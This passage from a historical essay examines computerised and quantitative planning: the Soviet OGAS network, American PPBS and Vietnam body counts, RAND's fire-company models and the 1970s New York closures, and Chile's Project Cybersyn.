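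Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in the 1960s. In his All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials OGAS, 20,000 local centres would collect data from factories and offices and connect to 200 intermediate centres, with Moscow at the top. These figures come from an article by the historian Diana Kurkovsky West, which the P2P Foundation's *Economic Cybernetics for Socialism* reprints in part. Glushkov later recalled telling the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that the system would cost at least 20 billion roubles over 15 years and eventually bring in 100 billion. Chile's Project Cybersyn, which began soon afterwards, relied on telex machines.

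Under OGAS, the state would still have planned the economy, but computer models would have helped it foresee shortages and surpluses. Glushkov also hoped for electronic money. The historian Benjamin Peters, whom Kurkovsky West quotes, considers the design hierarchical but also anti-bureaucratic and "decentralizing in principle", because people lower down would have had more information and more say in decisions. A ministry official, however, might mainly have noticed that Moscow would be able to see directly what was happening in his factories.

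Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the United States had launched ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, a year earlier, and the Soviet leadership felt it had to respond. Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had both promised support, but by Peters's account neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for starting with simpler uses of computers, such as controlling the lights in hen houses. His ministry also feared that a rival, the Central Statistical Administration, would run the network. The Politburo put off the national network and approved more computers for individual ministries and factories.

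A party congress endorsed OGAS by name in 1971, but the country ended up with many separate systems. Ericson counts almost 4,000 automated management systems installed between 1966 and 1978, including about 1,200 in enterprises and more than 1,300 controlling production processes. Kurkovsky West adds that factories and regions needed computers too urgently to wait for a central network.

### Ministries or machines?

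Historians mostly blame Soviet institutions for the failure of OGAS. Slava Gerovitch traced how the proposals changed as party and government agencies with their own interests passed them around. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his conclusion that the reformers wanted to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The abstract of a draft by Peters, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, partly blames "unregulated bureaucratic competition and infighting over resources". His later book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts this with ARPANET, which benefited from well-managed state subsidies and collaboration, according to the summary on MIT Press Bookstore's page.

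ARPANET linked a few research centres so that scientists could share computers, and nobody tried to run the American economy with it. Its success shows that a government could build a small network in 1969, but not that anyone could have built OGAS.

OGAS also faced serious technical problems. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, far fewer than the number of centres Glushkov wanted, while the United States had 62,500. Kurkovsky West cites the political scientist David Holloway, who wrote in 1976 that Soviet researchers had soon realised a central computer would need orders of magnitude more processing power than was then plausible. Many of them then moved towards a scheme in which Moscow would set broad proportions and let lower levels make most decisions. Elena Veduta, a Moscow economist who favours a different method of planning, writes in *Some Lessons on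 Planning for the Twenty-First Century* that Glushkov had no idea what software the system needed and installed hardware that did not work, and that the Finance Ministry stopped paying because the costs were huge. She also blames the research institutes for competing over money instead of developing a common method.

The technical limits are enough to explain why the full version of OGAS was never built, but not why the government failed to build even a modest network linking Gosplan to a few ministries. During the same years, it funded and equipped thousands of separate systems, each of which the head of a factory or ministry could control. Institutional self-interest better explains why these systems were not connected. With more cooperative ministries, the Soviet Union might have had a useful network for exchanging statistics by 1980, though probably not one that could calculate a detailed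 national plan.

### The same reports, sent faster

Even if the ministries had cooperated and the computers had been good enough, OGAS would have received its figures from managers who had reason to hide capacity and exaggerate results.

In the workshop example, a single false report can wipe out the whole gain from optimization. Suppose A's manager wants an easy target and reports that the machine can make 4 tops or 2 frames an hour, instead of 6 or 3. The computer assigns A to tops and B to frames, and the workshop makes 4 tables an hour. That is the best possible plan for the reported capacities, but the two machines made just as many tables when each worked alone. A finishes its work in 40 minutes, and planners cannot tell from the data that it is idle for the other 20.

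A network could have caught some kinds of fraud. If a supplier records 100 tons sent and the customer records 80 received, a computer can compare the two entries at once. Electronic money would have made this easier, since every payment would have left a record naming both parties. Officials in the meat campaign would have found it harder to count the same carcass twice as it passed between provinces. These checks work less well when the customer goes along with the lie, as Soviet customers often did, and they can't detect a machine that nobody has listed.

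Gardner observes that Kantorovich's school never dealt with the information problems in Soviet planning, and that solving them would have required much more radical reform than the school proposed. SOFE's economists did at least want stable targets, which would have given managers less reason to hide capacity. A fast network would have tempted planners to revise targets more often. In the earlier example of the ratchet effect, quarterly revisions cut the value of an extra ton to a seventeenth of its bonus. With OGAS, Moscow could have revised the target every month, which by the same formula would have cut that value to about a forty-ninth of the bonus.

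## Systems analysis in American government, 1961 to 1976

American planners in the 1960s had far more computers than their Soviet counterparts and worked for elected politicians. Many of them came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that grew out of wartime research for the US Air Force. RAND's economists had spent the 1950s comparing weapons by their cost and what they could do, a method they called systems analysis. When Robert McNamara, the president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defence in 1961, he hired several of these economists to change how the Pentagon spent its money.

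The old budget listed spending by service and type of expense, such as Air Force pay or Navy shipbuilding. It did not show what the country spent on deterring a nuclear attack, because that spending was split between the Air Force's bombers and missiles and the Navy's submarines. Under McNamara's Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), officials defined an output, such as the ability to strike back after a surprise attack, and put everything that contributed to it under one heading. Analysts then estimated what each alternative would cost over several years and how much it would add to the output. McNamara chose the combination that offered the best value and entered it in a five-year plan, from which the Pentagon drew up each year's budget.

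In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told civilian agencies to adopt the same system. Radin writes in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that the system's promoters assumed the new analysts would work at the top of each organisation and advise its senior people.

### Analysts who choose the goal

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1967) pointed out in *PPBS* that "efficiency" had come to mean two different things. One, which he called "pure efficiency", is finding the cheapest way to meet an objective that somebody else has set. If Congress told a road-safety agency to prevent 200 deaths a year, for example, and crash barriers would do it for $3 million and extra ambulances for $4 million, the analyst would recommend barriers.

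But the analyst may also find that another $1 million would prevent 100 more deaths, and that the next 100 after that would cost $20 million. A sensible analyst would report this and suggest aiming for 300. Wildavsky called this "mixed efficiency", because the analyst has changed the objective to suit the cost. The advice is useful, but it implies that preventing a death is worth $10,000 and not worth $200,000, which Congress never decided. Nobody can choose sensible ends without knowing what they cost, so it is hard to keep to the weak claim for technocracy, that politicians choose the ends and experts find the means.

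Wildavsky's practical objection was that nobody knew how to do what Johnson had ordered. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), which a Senate subcommittee reprinted, he argued that the Pentagon was a bad model for other departments because it could draw on a decade of RAND's research and people trained to use it. A department of education had neither, and its officials could not agree whether the output of a school was exam results, future earnings or good citizens. Agencies still had to describe all their programmes every year, and they produced huge amounts of paper that their leaders seldom used. Wildavsky wanted to keep policy analysis but separate it from the annual budget, so that good analysts could spend their time on a few important questions.

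Defenders of PPBS blamed the way the government had introduced it. Johnson had given agencies only months to start, and there were too few analysts. Congress also kept voting money under the old headings, so agencies had to prepare their budgets twice. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director, accepted that politicians would continue to bargain, but thought this made analysts more necessary. Farmers and shipbuilders had advocates in Washington, he argued, and somebody ought to argue for efficiency. The usual alternative, adding a little to last year's budget, also favours some goals over others, but nobody has to defend the choice.

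In June 1971 President Nixon's budget office told civilian agencies they could stop submitting PPBS documents. Congress had helped defeat the system, mostly by ignoring it. Wildavsky's practical objection explains this outcome better than his point about objectives does, because the Pentagon, which had the staff and experience, kept PPBS, and many civilian departments kept their analysts after dropping the paperwork.

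### Counting the dead in Vietnam

McNamara's Pentagon also relied on numbers to track the war in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland, the American commander there from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which his forces would be killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies could replace them. The war had no front line, so the Army measured progress by counting enemy dead. The body count was a proxy for progress toward the crossover point, which was itself a proxy for persuading North Vietnam to give up.

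Commanders with high body counts looked successful, so they had a reason to exaggerate, much as Soviet factory directors and English ambulance services did. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam, according to the Army War College's War Room. Most respondents thought units often inflated their counts. General Frederick Weyand, who had led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet.

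The incentive also endangered civilians, because a soldier could report a dead farmer as a dead guerrilla. In an operation in the Mekong Delta that ended in 1969, the 9th Infantry Division claimed almost 11,000 enemy dead but captured only about 750 weapons. *Newsweek* reported in 1972 one American official's estimate that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians.

The total for the whole war may have been closer to the truth. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that American estimates were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. Artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of the count, and those assessments were more cautious than the ones made by small patrols. Units also missed soldiers who died later of their wounds or in places the Americans never reached, which partly offset the exaggeration. However, a total can be nearly right because civilians wrongly counted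 as soldiers make up for soldiers who were not counted.

Even an error of that size could mislead a general looking for a crossover point. If the enemy could replace 100,000 soldiers a year and reported losses were 110,000, the war would seem to be going well. But if the reports were 20 per cent too high, real losses would be about 92,000, and the enemy's army would be growing.

Accurate body counts would not have made the strategy work, because North Vietnam could call up more people to replace its losses, or avoid battle until it had. McNamara's own systems analysts warned in 1967 that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore control its losses, so the body count is poor evidence against systems analysis as such. The Army was using the count in place of an aim that it had never made clear. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that almost 70 per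 cent of the generals in Kinnard's survey were uncertain of the war's objectives.

Reporters in Saigon doubted the figures for years, but their newspapers and broadcasters kept repeating them. Courts mostly refused to rule on the war. Voters had more effect. Johnson decided not to run again in 1968, and Nixon began withdrawing troops the following year, but the Army kept counting bodies during the withdrawal.

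### A square-root law for fire engines

In 1968 New York's mayor, John Lindsay, brought RAND in to work on the city's problems. The most successful project was for the fire department. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) reports that alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. Peter Kolesar was one of the project's researchers. The team slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and spent months sorting out five years of punch cards that nobody had analysed.

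The department had first responded to the rising workload by adding companies, which are crews that each have their own fire engine or ladder truck. In 1967 it put a new company, Engine 85, into the Bronx firehouse of Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's work. A year later Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe quotes RAND's explanation in a defence of her relative John O'Hagan, the department's chief at the time. Dispatchers had to send three engines to an alarm if they could, but at busy times they often had only one to send. The extra company let them send a second engine, in many cases to a rubbish fire or a false alarm. RAND and the department therefore introduced "adaptive response", which sent fewer companies at first to alarm boxes with a record of minor calls.

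The larger questions were how many companies the city needed and where to put them. Kolesar wondered aloud why there was no simple law of fire protection, and the project's leader, Edward Blum, said he already knew it, because "Distance is the square root of area." If a city has four times as many companies, each covers a quarter of the area, and the average trip is half as long. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, tested the idea against simulations and real measurements. For a district of area *A* with *n* companies available,

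average distance = *k* × √(*A*/*n*)

where *k* is a constant that depends on things like the street layout.

Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) calculates how many fire companies are available by subtracting the average number of busy companies from the total. That average is the alarm rate multiplied by the total time that companies spend on each alarm. For example, if there are six alarms an hour and each takes up one company for half an hour, three companies are busy on average.

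Losing a company matters more when fewer are available. In a district with six companies, all usually free, closing one lengthens the average trip by a factor of √(6/5), or about 10 per cent. In a district of the same size where three of the six are usually out on calls, closing one lengthens it by a factor of √(3/2), or about 22 per cent. On summer evenings in the Bronx, about half the companies were typically busy.

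A planner could still use this formula to close companies in busy districts, because a percentage increase is only one way to measure the loss. The table compares a small, busy district with a large, quiet one, using a *k* of 0.6.

| | Busy district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Area (square miles) | 3 | 12 |
| Companies stationed there | 6 | 4 |
| Companies usually available | 3 | 4 |
| Average distance now (miles) | 0.60 | 1.04 |
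| Average distance after one closure (miles) | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| Building fires a day | 10 | 1 |
| Extra miles to building fires each day | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The same formula can lead a planner to close a fire company in either district, depending on the goal. A planner who wants to give both districts similar protection will close one in the busy district, because its average trip will still be much shorter than the quiet district's, but one who wants engines to reach the average building fire as soon as possible will close one in the quiet district.

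RAND's researchers understood this. One of them, Kenneth Rider, built a model with an adjustable setting, like the one for inequality in the Norwegian helicopter study, that balanced the shortest average response time citywide against equal response times across regions. The department chose something close to equal times. O'Hagan told a court in 1974 that it had sorted 21 regions into seven types by fire hazard, then looked for regions where companies arrived faster than in others of the same type. The department took companies from those regions.

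### The closures

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. In late November 1974, as the city ran out of money, it ordered eight more closures for mid-December. In July 1975 the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies, but it reopened all of them within about two weeks when more money arrived. Seven more closed that November. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations by 1978 and ten companies permanently disbanded.

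Rodrick and Deborah Wallace, epidemiologists who had begun reading RAND's fire reports in 1973, came to believe that these cuts had caused a disaster. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, argues that fire was spreading through poor neighbourhoods like a contagious disease. In their account, slower and smaller responses let more buildings burn, and landlords abandoned the buildings nearby, which then burned too. The journalist Joe Flood made a related case in *The Fires* (2010). According to *The Fires Next Time*, a review in New Politics, Flood blames a combination of the city's lack of money, a mayor and a fire chief who believed that rational management could do more with less, and a RAND model that reassured them. The reviewer objects that this leaves out race.

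### Errors in the model

The Wallaces' most important criticism is of RAND's proxy, the time a company took to get from the firehouse to the alarm box. Getting water on the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and usually took longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. The Wallaces quote an internal memo in which RAND researcher Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed using fire damage records to find out.

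*Fire Severity and Response Distance*, a later RAND study, found that in frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were already serious when companies arrived typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile they travelled. At that rate, the extra 0.13 miles in the busy district would raise that share by less than 1 per cent. This is good evidence that slightly longer trips alone did not burn down the Bronx, but it has little bearing on nights when every nearby company was already out.

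Averages can hide such nights. Suppose the busy district has five companies available half the time and one the other half. The average is still three, but the average trip is 0.75 miles instead of 0.60, because losing two companies lengthens trips more than gaining two shortens them. This example exaggerates the swings, and Kolesar and Blum found that using the average number available was usually accurate enough. The Wallaces wanted planners to prepare for the worst hours, which is reasonable for an emergency service.

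RAND's data on speed were limited. It timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units, none of them engines and 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. Wolfe explains that engines lacked accurate odometers and that the busiest companies were already overworked. Some firefighters threw the stopwatches against the firehouse wall. But researchers have since confirmed the results in other cities, and the body that rates American fire departments for insurers still uses RAND's travel-time equation, according to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*. The speed estimates were probably the least harmful of the model's faults.

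### Who burned the Bronx?

The fires began before the closures. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, and the department was still adding companies in the Bronx in 1970. According to figures Wolfe takes from the department's annual reports, building fires in the Bronx rose from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976, an increase of 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the whole city. By 1978 the Bronx figure had fallen to 10,054, although the department had not reopened the companies it closed in 1972 and 1974. This decline does not show that the closures were harmless, because many of the buildings most likely to burn had already gone by then. The borough lost about 300,000 people during the 1970s.

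The historian Bench Ansfield argues in a 2025 book that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance (Temple University, 2025). New insurance plans, run jointly by government and private insurers, offered payouts far above the falling value of the buildings, according to Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire*. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx* describes a landlord who bought a building for $5,000, insured it for at least 50 times as much and hired a handyman to burn it in the summer of 1976.

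Nobody knows how common arson was. Flood puts it at less than 7 per cent of fires in the late 1970s. A fire chief estimated in 1977 that investigators would find arson in 25 to 40 per cent of building fires if they had time to examine them all. According to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, similar fires displaced about half a million people across the United States during the decade, which suggests a cause beyond New York's fire department. The comparison is imperfect because the federal housing department was promoting RAND's models to other cities.

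Arson and closures could also make each other worse, because a landlord's fire does more damage when the nearest company is out on another call. The most likely explanation is that insurance, abandonment and poverty caused most of the fires, and that the cuts made some of them worse. The records of fires and deaths don't support the Wallaces' stronger claim that the cuts triggered the epidemic. Deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, before the closures, and were 289 in 1976.

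### Using the model as cover

People rather than models made several of the most important decisions. The mayor's office asked for the closures and decided how much to save. RAND had found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day although alarms peaked in the evening, and it proposed several ways to match the number of companies to the number of alarms. The firefighters' union defeated them all. RAND's analysts then had to look for the least harmful closures within limits that others had set.

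Officials also used one of the models beyond its limits. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* warns that the model gives only a general picture and cannot evaluate specific sites. The Wallaces write that a model of this general kind was the only one behind the closures of 1972 and 1974. A more detailed model, which estimated travel times to every alarm box, was not ready until 1975.

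The evidence of political pressure is mixed. Green and Kolesar admit that some of the considerations were "overtly political". The Wallaces say that the companies that reopened were mainly in racially integrated areas, some of which had the influence to fight the cuts. Flood accuses O'Hagan of manipulating the results to protect powerful neighbourhoods, and quotes an aide who said that O'Hagan would order another run when he disliked an answer. Wolfe replies that repeated runs are a normal part of using a simulation. She also points to a Queens assemblyman who protested in 1972 and lost his engine company anyway. The aide's remark fits either account, and only records of the runs could show which is right.

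The models were useful in court. Residents and firefighters sued over the 1972 closures five days before the closures were due. In *Maye v. Lindsay*, Judge Stewart (1972) found that the plaintiffs had raised a "substantial question" about whether the city was discriminating against poor, mostly minority districts, but he refused to stop the closures because they had little evidence of the harm that would follow. Judge Cannella (1974) heard the second case, *Towns v. Beame*, over two days and ruled on the eve of the closures. He assumed for the sake of argument that the residents of seven of the eight areas were mainly racial minorities, which obliged the city to explain its choice. The city produced RAND's reports. Cannella accepted that it had relied on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data", and he called the location of the closures "fortuitous".

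The rule of taking fire companies from places with fast responses was bound to affect crowded districts, where firehouses stood close together because there were so many fires. The pattern therefore followed from the department's objective, which no judge examined, though this does not prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Judge Cannella thought courts should not second-guess how a city used its resources. Both lawsuits ended without a trial.

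Elections did not change the policy either. Abraham Beame had opposed RAND's contracts as city comptroller, but after he became mayor in 1974 his administration used RAND's work to defend its closures. In 1976 his housing commissioner, Roger Starr, proposed speeding up the loss of population from declining neighbourhoods so that the city could cut services there. An outcry from black communities eventually forced Starr out. The Wallaces see the fire closures as an earlier form of this "planned shrinkage", but Starr's proposal came after most of the closures and is weak evidence of why the department chose those companies to close.

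Critics struggled to get their technical objections heard. When the Wallaces complained to the federal housing department in 1976, an official replied that scientific organisations were the proper place to challenge the models' quality. The journal *Management Science* printed their criticism in 1980, after the city had made its cuts. It also printed *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, in which the modellers complained that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years.

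In 2011 the department listed 20 more companies for closure, again using average response times, according to UFOA, the fire officers' union. This time the City Council negotiated a budget that kept all of them open.

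## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

Salvador Allende narrowly won Chile's presidency in 1970, promising to bring in socialism by constitutional means. His government soon owned more industry than it could manage. The historian Eden Medina counts more than 150 companies under state control by the end of 1971, including twelve of Chile's twenty largest (*Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, 2015). Fewer than a quarter of the firms the government took over in the first year were on its original list for nationalization, and workers had sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes.

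The government replaced the old managers with officials known as interventors. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, explains that the government divided these posts equally among the coalition's parties, regardless of how many competent people each party had. Many interventors worked hard and knew their jobs, but others were unqualified and a few were corrupt. In some factories, workers refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

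Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at Corfo, the state development agency in charge of nationalisation. As a student he had worked for a consultancy headed by Stafford Beer, a British former steel manager who applied cybernetics to companies. Flores wrote to Beer in July 1971 to ask how cybernetics could help manage the new state enterprises. Beer arrived in Santiago on 4 November and explained his plan to Allende in the presidential palace eight days later.

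### Beer's viable system model

Beer thought that every organisation able to survive in a changing world had the same five parts, which he modelled on the human nervous system. He called this the viable system model. In the model, the same pattern repeats at every scale, so a plant has its own five parts and also belongs to an enterprise, which belongs to an industry.

| System | Job | In a state enterprise | In Corfo |
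|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the work | Individual plants | Committees for textiles, steel, forestry and so on |
| 2 | Carries figures between units and upwards | Information office | Telex network and data processing |
| 3 | Runs daily operations | Operations manager | General management |
| 4 | Plans ahead | Development manager | Planning office |
| 5 | Sets the overall direction | Interventor and board | Chief executive |

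The model relies on the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs as much variety as the thing it controls, where variety is the number of different states a system can be in. A ministry cannot have a suitable response ready for everything that might go wrong in hundreds of factories, so Beer's model lets each level deal with its own problems and pass up only those it cannot settle in time.

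If 300 firms each report ten figures a day and one figure in a hundred is abnormal, the 3,000 figures include 30 problems. If the firms' managers solve nine out of ten themselves, only three reach the committees above them. Most local knowledge can therefore stay in the factory, which partly answers Hayek's objection that a central planner could never collect it.

Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, easily followed the biology in Beer's model. When Beer reached System 5, the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." Allende also insisted that the system be decentralised and anti-bureaucratic, and that workers take part in it.

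But Allende had also told an interviewer that he favoured a centralised economy, in which enterprises would follow the government's production plans. Beer's model could accommodate both wishes, because the top level chose the goals and could sacrifice one division's needs to those of the others. Factories would be free to choose their methods as long as they met their targets.

### The four parts

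Chile had about 50 computers, and the state computing company could spare time on only one of them. Beer and a small Chilean team designed a system around it, which they named Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". It had four parts:

- **Cybernet** linked factories to Santiago by telex, a machine that sends typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed.
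- **Cyberstride** was the software that checked the factories' figures. The consultants Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version in London while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one.
- **CHECO** was a simulator of the Chilean economy, on which officials could try out a policy before adopting it.
- **The operations room** had seven chairs in a circle, facing screens on the walls. Slide projectors behind the screens imitated electronic displays, and the people in the chairs chose what to look at by pressing large buttons.

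Glushkov's OGAS would have needed thousands of computer centres. Cybersyn could manage with one computer because it collected very little from each factory.

### Forty-eight absent workers

Before a factory joined, engineers visited it, drew a flowchart of its production and chose the most important figures. Medina puts the number at about five in one account and ten to twelve in another. The figures usually covered raw materials, energy and the share of workers absent that day, which the team used as a proxy for "social unease". The engineers also set a normal range for each figure.

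A hypothetical blanket mill has 400 workers, of whom about 20, or 5 per cent, are absent on an ordinary day. The engineers have set an acceptable range of 3 to 8 per cent. On Tuesday 48 workers are absent, or 12 per cent. The mill sends the figure to Santiago by telex, and an operator enters it into the computer.

Cyberstride used a forecasting method that the statisticians Harrison and Stevens had published in 1971, rather than just comparing the figure with a fixed limit. An unusual figure might be a one-off, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend, and the method updated the likelihood of each explanation with every new report.

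A simplified version has only two explanations. Suppose freak days are three times as common as lasting jumps, so that after Tuesday's report the chance of a lasting jump is 25 per cent. On Wednesday 46 people are away. If Tuesday was a freak, a second figure that high might turn up one time in 50. If absence has jumped to a new level, it might turn up one time in two. The chance of a lasting jump is now

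(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.89

and the software raises an alert. Beer called this an "algedonic signal", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

At first only the mill's interventor would receive the alert. The cause might be a cancelled bus route, which someone at the mill could discover in an hour but an official in Santiago might never guess. If absenteeism returned to normal within an agreed time, nobody higher up would have to be told. Otherwise the alert would go to Corfo's textile committee, then Corfo's general management, then senior officials meeting in the operations room, and finally the chief executive.

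Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom". If the limit were one day, the committee would be running the mill, but if it were three months, the mill might stand half empty all winter before anyone helped.

Cyberstride only flagged figures that had drifted out of range. It had no objective, so it was not really an optimizer. This made it less dangerous than a system pursuing a badly chosen target, but also less useful for planning. A mill that steadily made blankets nobody wanted would never have set off an alert. A manager who wanted to avoid scrutiny could also report normal figures, as Soviet managers had learned to do.

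### What ran, and how fast

The team's daily routine was cruder than Beer's design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office received the factories' figures every afternoon, processed them and sent the results straight to Corfo, without first notifying the interventors or giving them time to fix problems. If he remembered correctly, the team was not following the rule meant to protect the factories' independence.

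Cybersyn did not work in real time. Factories reported once a day, and the team had trouble getting managers to remember to report. When delays on the first computer, an IBM, passed 48 hours, the team moved to a Burroughs machine that was in less demand. Raúl Espejo, the project's director in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". This was still much faster than Chile's older economic statistics, which had taken six months.

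Allende told Congress in May 1973 that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, together earning half of the sector's revenue, were in the system to some extent. BLOPIG's *Project Cybersyn*, a 2026 blog post, puts the number of fully connected factories at about twenty. Both figures could be right if many enterprises had a telex machine and a few indicators but no finished model. Allende's figure is not evidence that a computer was supervising a quarter of state industry.

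According to Medina, Cybernet was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972, and Beer telexed a colleague in England that they had done the impossible. CHECO never got past the experimental stage. Its builders tested it on national statistics and blamed the disappointing results on the age of the data. They may have been right, but a faulty model of the economy could also explain the results.

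The team finished a prototype of the operations room at the end of 1972, and Allende visited it, but nobody ever ran the economy from it. Espejo acknowledges a criticism that the room had many screens for incoming information but few ways to send decisions out.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 Chile's truck owners went on strike to stop the government from setting up a state haulage company. Shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them. The strike threatened food and fuel supplies across a country more than 4,000 km long. Many of its supporters hoped it would bring Allende down.

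Flores set up an emergency centre in Santiago, where officials and members of the Cybersyn team read about 2,000 telexes a day. Telexes came in about blocked roads, factories short of fuel and the locations of empty trucks. Officials matched these reports to one another and telexed back instructions. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at Corfo, credited the network with letting the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against some 40,000 on strike.

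BLOPIG calls this the clearest evidence that the idea behind Cybersyn worked. It is good evidence for the telex network, but very little evidence about the rest of the system. Participants praise the speed of the messages, and none describes Cyberstride or CHECO choosing a route. Kantorovich's methods might have found a better way to assign 200 trucks, but only if someone first knew where the trucks were and which roads were open. In a crisis that changed by the hour, getting this information quickly probably mattered more than finding the best plan.

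Most of the testimony comes from people who built or ran the network and had reason to be proud of it. The government also brought three senior military officers into the cabinet, so the telex network was not the only reason it survived. But the network clearly impressed Allende, who made Flores his economy minister. Afterwards, Corfo used it to compile a daily report for the president on production, transport and shortages.

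The truck owners struck again in August 1973. The government again used the network to find out which roads were open and which trucks it could use, but the network could not stop people from attacking the vehicles that kept running. By the middle of the month, 20 people were dead, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*.

### "Mr Beer's Big Brother"

The Chilean press discovered the project in early 1973. The news magazine *Ercilla* ran an article headed "Mr Beer's 'Big Brother'", and the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* announced a "secret plan" by Allende's coalition to control Chileans by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* warned that if Beer succeeded he would have created "one of the most powerful weapons in history".

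Medina considers such criticism overstated, partly because the system collected so little information. The government could not learn what workers said to each other from the dozen numbers it received each day from a blanket mill. The critics had a stronger case about consent. Chileans had elected a president who promised to nationalise industry, but the project was more than a year old before most of them could have read about it.

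Beer shared some of the critics' fears. In April 1973 he warned that the system could become an instrument of oppression if officials took it apart and used only the pieces they liked. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had already invited him to build something similar.

Beer's main safeguard was to give workers control of the system. He wanted them to build the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than "the man whose life is spent working in it". The engineers were told to consult workers' committees, but many talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers never learned that Cybersyn existed. The team had prepared training courses, but the coup came before they could have much effect.

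At Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, workers used the charts of production figures to argue for bonuses. The information could thus be useful on the shop floor, but its use there depended on a sympathetic interventor, and the factory dropped the system when he left.

The operations room also showed whom its designers expected to be in charge. Beer chose large buttons because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type, and he wanted to get rid of "the girl" who would otherwise sit between them and the machine. He hoped the buttons would also make the room suitable for workers' committees. Medina observes that the design reflected the assumptions that power would stay with men and that "worker" meant a factory worker, not a secretary.

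Beer had a separate plan for citizens, Project Cyberfolk. A sample of households would each have a meter to show how pleased or displeased they were during a political broadcast, and the government or the television studio would see the result at once. Beer thought this would let the government respond to the public instead of suppressing disagreement, but the national system was never built.

The meters would have been a fast but poor proxy for consent. If approval fell during a speech about food prices, the president would not know whether people disliked the policy, disbelieved the figures or were hungry. The president might also learn to give more pleasing speeches without changing anything else. Elections are much slower, but they let voters remove the president.

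### A team with different aims

By late 1972 Beer's aims had grown from managing factories to reforming the whole of government. He drew up a larger scheme in which Cybersyn was only one source of information, and he argued that the parts would work as intended only if people changed how they made decisions.

Espejo, who had to get the system running, wrote to Beer in May 1973 that ideological problems were secondary for the moment. He thought that effective economic solutions would help to dismantle the bureaucracy. Many of the engineers also saw their work as technical. Flores, as a minister, faced inflation, a lack of foreign credit and the danger of a coup, and he concluded that technology could do little about any of them.

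T. Kohn, an engineer who had modelled textile factories, told Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by Cybersyn's central idea, and that few of his own colleagues seemed to understand it. He said managers accepted the system as long as it made their usual methods more efficient. He feared that it could create more bureaucracy if the team handled it badly.

### Neither a success nor a failure

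On 8 September 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up and dismantled the room.

Project Cybersyn came too late to have caused Chile's early economic growth under Allende, though admirers sometimes credit it. In Allende's first year in office, output rose by almost 14 per cent and the whole economy by nearly 8 per cent. BLOPIG states that these increases came "partly as a result of Project Cybersyn", but that year ended in the week Beer first landed in Santiago, and the software produced nothing until the following March. Medina attributes the growth to higher employment and a 30 per cent rise in real wages, which gave people more money to spend.

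It would be equally unfair to blame Cybersyn for the collapse that followed. The system tracked the flow of materials and goods through factories, but it could not control prices, the black market or strikes, or undo the American government's efforts to cut off Chile's credit. Since most factories never had a finished model, we can't say whether the full system would have made them more productive.

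Some questions about Cybersyn can still be answered despite the coup. By April 1973 the team had been working for well over a year, and Kohn's complaints about managers and the neglect of workers had nothing to do with the army. These problems might have been solved with more time, or they might have become permanent.

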